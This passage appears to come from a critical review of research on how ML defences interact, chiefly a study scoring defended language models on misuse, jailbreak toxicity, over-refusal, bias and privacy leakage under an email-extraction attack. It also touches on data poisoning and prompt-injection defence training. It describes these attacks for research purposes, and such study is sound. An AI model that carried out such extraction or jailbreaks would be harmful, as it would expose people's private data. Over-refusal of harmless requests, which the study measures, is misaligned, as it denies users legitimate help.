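| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

The synergy is strong with 67 poisoned records and almost absent with 3,367. The defence limits each record's influence, but thousands of records pushing the model in the same direction still have a large combined effect. A researcher who tested only one amount of poison would have reached the wrong general conclusion. Regazzoni and colleagues found a similar pattern in power analysis, where a parity bit helped the attacker only at intermediate noise levels.

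Research on the reverse effect is also mixed. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites two studies in which differentially private training made models more vulnerable to adversarial examples, and a third that found such models can be robust.

Waheed and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training helps an attacker infer a person's race or sex from a model's output. On census data the attack became about two percentage points more accurate. On face photographs the results for race rose and fell with no clear pattern, and the adversarial training had not worked well. They rightly call the result inconclusive.

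They are less cautious about model theft, in which an attacker trains a copy of a model on its outputs. They suggest that adversarial training may make theft easier, because copies often agreed more closely with the original when the training was stronger. But their table has no figures for copies of undefended models. In a separate experiment in the same paper, copies agreed with undefended originals 99% of the time on census data and 87% on CIFAR-10. The corresponding ranges for adversarially trained models were 95–98% and 79–87%. The two set-ups may differ, but these figures show no sign that adversarial training makes theft easier on either data set.

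Amulet can't yet combine two defences that both change how a model trains, so it can't show what happens when a developer trains a model for both robustness and privacy.

### Nine risk scores for language models

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, applied the same idea to language models on a larger scale. Their method, CrossRiskEval, gives every model nine scores, and a higher score always means more risk:

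| Category | Score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Misuse | Answering harmful requests |
| | Toxicity | Toxic language in responses to jailbreak prompts |
| | Exaggerated safety | Refusing harmless requests |
| Fairness | Bias recognition | Failing to tell stereotypes from their opposites |
| | Bias agreement | Agreeing with stereotyped statements |
| | Bias query | Answering questions that assume a stereotype |
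| Privacy | Privacy agreement | Judging privacy questions differently from most people |
| | Privacy query | Answering direct requests for private information |
| | Privacy leakage | Revealing real email addresses under an extraction attack |

Some of these scores reflect a real attack more closely than others. Privacy leakage measures whether an attacker obtains real data, while privacy agreement measures the model's opinions. Exaggerated safety means over-refusal, so some of the conflicts in the study only make the model less useful.

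Meng and colleagues tested 32 defended models. They created 18 for controlled tests by applying six defences to each of three base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Two of the defences targeted safety, two fairness and two privacy. The developers of various defences had released the other 14 models, which had 7 to 13 billion parameters. Meng and colleagues compared each defended model with its base model on the six scores outside the category that its defence targeted.

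For each score, they calculated the relative change:

relative change = (average after − average before) / max(average before, 0.001) × 100%

They ran both models five times on the same prompts, using the same five random seeds, one per run. A seed is a number that determines the model's random choices of words. They then used a paired t-test to check whether the five differences between matched runs were consistent enough that chance was an unlikely explanation. A statistically significant rise (p < 0.05) counts as a conflict and a significant fall as a synergy. Any other result is inconclusive and doesn't show that the defence had no effect.

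Relative change can make a trivial difference look large. When Meng and colleagues trained Gemma with a safety defence, its score on bias queries rose from 0.0021 to 0.0042, an increase of 100%. The published figures fit a test of 95 questions asked five times each, which would mean that risky answers rose from one to two out of 475. If the score before the defence is zero, the formula divides by 0.001 instead. A released version of Mistral trained to reduce gender bias went from 0 to 0.029 on privacy queries, so its increase is calculated as 2,900%.

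To limit this problem, they left a comparison out of their totals if the score started at 0.05 or less and changed by less than 0.05. This removed 11 of 108 comparisons in the controlled tests and 15 of 84 for the released models. (The paper gives both 73 and 69 as the number left for the released models, but 84 minus 15 is 69, and only 69 fits the overall total of 166.)

The rule removes every fall from a starting score below 0.05, because such a score can't fall by 0.05, but it keeps large rises. At most six of the study's conflicts are large rises from such a low start, so this bias has little effect on the totals. Meng and colleagues also seem to have applied the rule inconsistently, because their published scores imply 16 exclusions in the controlled tests instead of 11.

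### Conflicts and synergies

Of the 166 comparisons, 128 were significant, or 77.1%. The two settings gave quite different results:

| Setting | Conflicts | Synergies | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled tests | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| Released models | 41 | 8 | 20 |

Meng and colleagues report that most significant interactions increase the other risk. This is true overall, but in the controlled tests conflicts only narrowly outnumber synergies. There the result also depends on what the defence targets:

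| Target of the defence | Conflicts | Synergies |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 17 |
| Fairness | 22 | 8 |
| Privacy | 11 | 12 |

Safety defences, the group closest to jailbreak defences, lowered other risks about twice as often as they raised them. This could be because a model that learns to refuse harmful requests also refuses some requests for private information and agrees with stereotypes less often. Fairness defences may do the opposite if they train the model to give a balanced answer where it used to refuse. The study doesn't test either explanation.

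The released models may show more conflicts because some of their defences did more damage to the models' general abilities. In the controlled tests, Meng and colleagues checked every model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the largest drop was 2.4 percentage points. They report no such check for the released models. The released models also use different base models and defences, so their results can't be compared directly with those of the controlled tests.

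The same defence can have opposite effects on different models. Direct preference optimisation, used as a safety defence, raised the privacy-agreement score by 28.3% on Llama-3.2-1B but lowered it by 8.9% on Llama-3.1-8B and 3.3% on Gemma. A developer therefore can't look up a defence's effects in a table of known interactions, as a designer of elliptic-curve chips can with the survey by Fan and colleagues.

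### A privacy risk that direct questions missed

The most worrying result comes from a released version of Mistral-7B trained with Safe Unlearning, a method meant to remove harmful knowledge. The model refused every direct request for private information both before and after this training, so its privacy-query score stayed at zero. But under the extraction attack, the share of correct email addresses rose from 33.8% to 54.1%, a relative increase of 60.1%.

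An auditor who asked only direct questions would have seen no privacy problem in either model. Smith and colleagues found the same weakness in tests of image classifiers, where a stronger attack exposed leakage the usual attack had missed.

It is less clear what the defence changed. Company email addresses often follow a pattern, such as firstname.surname, so a model can get some right by guessing. The training could have made the model recall more addresses, guess better, or refuse less often when asked in this way. Testing the model on invented employees of the same company would show how often it follows the pattern.

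A Vicuna-based model with the same kind of defence showed no change in leakage, so Safe Unlearning doesn't always increase this risk.

### What the significance test covers

The 166 tests at the 5% level would produce about eight false positives even if no defence had any effect. Meng and colleagues mention no correction for multiple testing. It can't explain the overall result, because eight is far fewer than 128, but it does make individual borderline results less trustworthy.

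A few results labelled significant also don't match the published figures. With direct preference optimisation, for example, Gemma's privacy-leakage score fell from 0.520 to 0.369, with standard deviations of 0.256 and 0.111 over the five runs. However the runs are paired, the standard deviation of the five differences can't be smaller than the gap between those two numbers, about 0.146. The test statistic is therefore at most

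0.151 / (0.146 / √5) ≈ 2.3

and five pairs need at least 2.78 for significance at the 5% level. At least two other results marked as synergies in the controlled tests fail the same check. Correcting them would hardly change the totals.

The choice of what to repeat matters much more. The five runs use the same trained model and prompts, and differ only in the random choice of words. The test therefore shows that a difference between two particular models is stable, but not that the defence would cause it again if the training were repeated. Many of the released models gave identical scores in all five runs, so even a tiny difference between two of them would look certain.

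Two versions of the same model, trained with the same defence but a different random order of examples, might also differ in privacy or bias. This variation could partly explain the opposite effects on different base models. To measure it, researchers would have to train a model with each defence several times and treat each trained model, not each evaluation run, as one observation. Říha and colleagues faced a similar problem with chips, where the layout of a single circuit could have influenced the result.

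### Would harmless training have the same effect?

A defended model differs from its base model both because it has learned the defence and because it has had extra training. To separate these effects, Meng and colleagues picked four conflicts and trained the same base models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using similar settings and numbers of steps.

| Model and defence | Risk | Change after defence | Change after maths training |
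|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, privacy defence | Misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fairness defence | Privacy agreement | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fairness defence | Privacy agreement | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, fairness defence | Misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% |

The defence raised the risk more than maths training did in all four cases, which is good evidence that extra training alone doesn't explain these conflicts. In two of the cases, though, maths training raised the risk about a third as much as the defence did.

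The last column also shows that harmless training, unrelated to any defence, changed these scores by between 6% and 20%. At least 30 of the 79 significant changes in the controlled tests were smaller than 10%, and some of those probably come from fine-tuning in general rather than from a defence.

This distinction matters a great deal for fixing the problem, because changing the defence's training examples won't help much if fine-tuning of any kind weakens a model's refusals. It matters less for deciding whether to release the model, since the risk is higher whatever the cause.

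### Neurons with opposite effects on two risks

Meng and colleagues also studied individual neurons in the models in seven cases: four clear conflicts, one weak conflict and two synergies. Neurons are units inside the network that each produce one number, called an activation, as the model processes text.

The researchers first looked for the neurons with the most influence on each risk. As a simple measure of risk, they used the probability of a telltale word, such as "Sure" in response to a harmful request. They then took the neurons that mattered for both the target risk and the other risk, and raised and lowered each one's activation. If raising the activation reduced one risk and increased the other, they called the neuron "conflict-entangled". If both risks rose or fell together, they called it a same-effect neuron.

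They found between 30 and 185 conflict-entangled neurons in every case, including the two synergies, so their presence doesn't predict a conflict. In the four clear conflicts, the defence shifted the activations of conflict-entangled neurons 1.14 to 2.19 times as much as those of same-effect neurons. In the two synergies, it shifted the activations of same-effect neurons more.

To test whether these changes contributed to the conflicts, Meng and colleagues ran the defended model with the conflict-entangled neurons reset to their base-model activations. In Gemma with a fairness defence, the probability of the telltale word had risen from 4.0% to 38.2%. Restoring 165 neurons lowered it to 9.5%, undoing 84% of the rise. Restoring the same number of similar neurons from the same layers had no such effect. Across the five conflicts, restoration undid between 21.5% and 94.8% of the rise.

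This experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the neurons directly and observed the effect. But the telltale word is only a proxy for the risk. The experiment also can't show that these neurons are the main cause, and in two of the cases most of the rise remained after the change.

### Freezing the neurons during training

The next step was to prevent the change from happening. In what Meng and colleagues call Conflict-Aware Freezing, the developer trains the defence as usual but keeps the weights attached to the conflict-entangled neurons fixed at their original values. They tested this on the five conflicts with the full risk scores:

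| Model and defence | Risk | Base model | Usual defence | Defence with freezing | Share of rise offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, fairness | Privacy agreement | 0.321 | 0.436 | 0.396 | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, privacy | Misuse | 0.371 | 0.502 | 0.419 | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fairness | Privacy agreement | 0.297 | 0.355 | 0.310 | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, privacy | Bias recognition | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.590 | 100% |
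| Gemma-2-2B, fairness | Privacy agreement | 0.319 | 0.377 | 0.262 | 196% |

All five models still met the original target for the defence, and their MMLU scores were slightly higher than with the usual defence. Freezing also affects very little of the model. In the first case, it involved 52 of about 131,000 neurons of the same type.

The 100% in the fourth row refers to a rise of less than one percentage point. In the last row, freezing brought the risk well below the base model's, which preventing a harmful change wouldn't explain alone. Freezing also changes the rest of the training, and part of the improvement could come from that.

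Freezing the same number of randomly chosen neurons would test this. Meng and colleagues made such a comparison when they restored activations but report none for freezing. They also report only one non-target risk for each frozen model, so freezing might have worsened one of the other scores instead. A developer can use the method only after finding a conflict, because it requires knowing which two risks to compare.

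### Prompt injection and larger models

None of the nine scores measures prompt injection. Jailbreak prompts appear only in the toxicity test, which measures how offensive the response's language is, not whether the jailbreak succeeded. Politely worded harmful instructions could therefore receive a low toxicity score. The study also deliberately excludes filters because it is about changes inside the model.

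It therefore can't settle whether defence training against prompt injection makes jailbreaks easier, as Li and Zhao's figures for Meta SecAlign suggest. To settle that, researchers would need to train a model several times both with and without the defence, and choose the jailbreaks before seeing how either version responds.

The largest model in the study has 13 billion parameters, and most are much smaller. Commercial developers train far larger models and usually teach safety, fairness and privacy together, so a later stage of training may repair damage from an earlier one. They could check this by running the nine tests after each stage.
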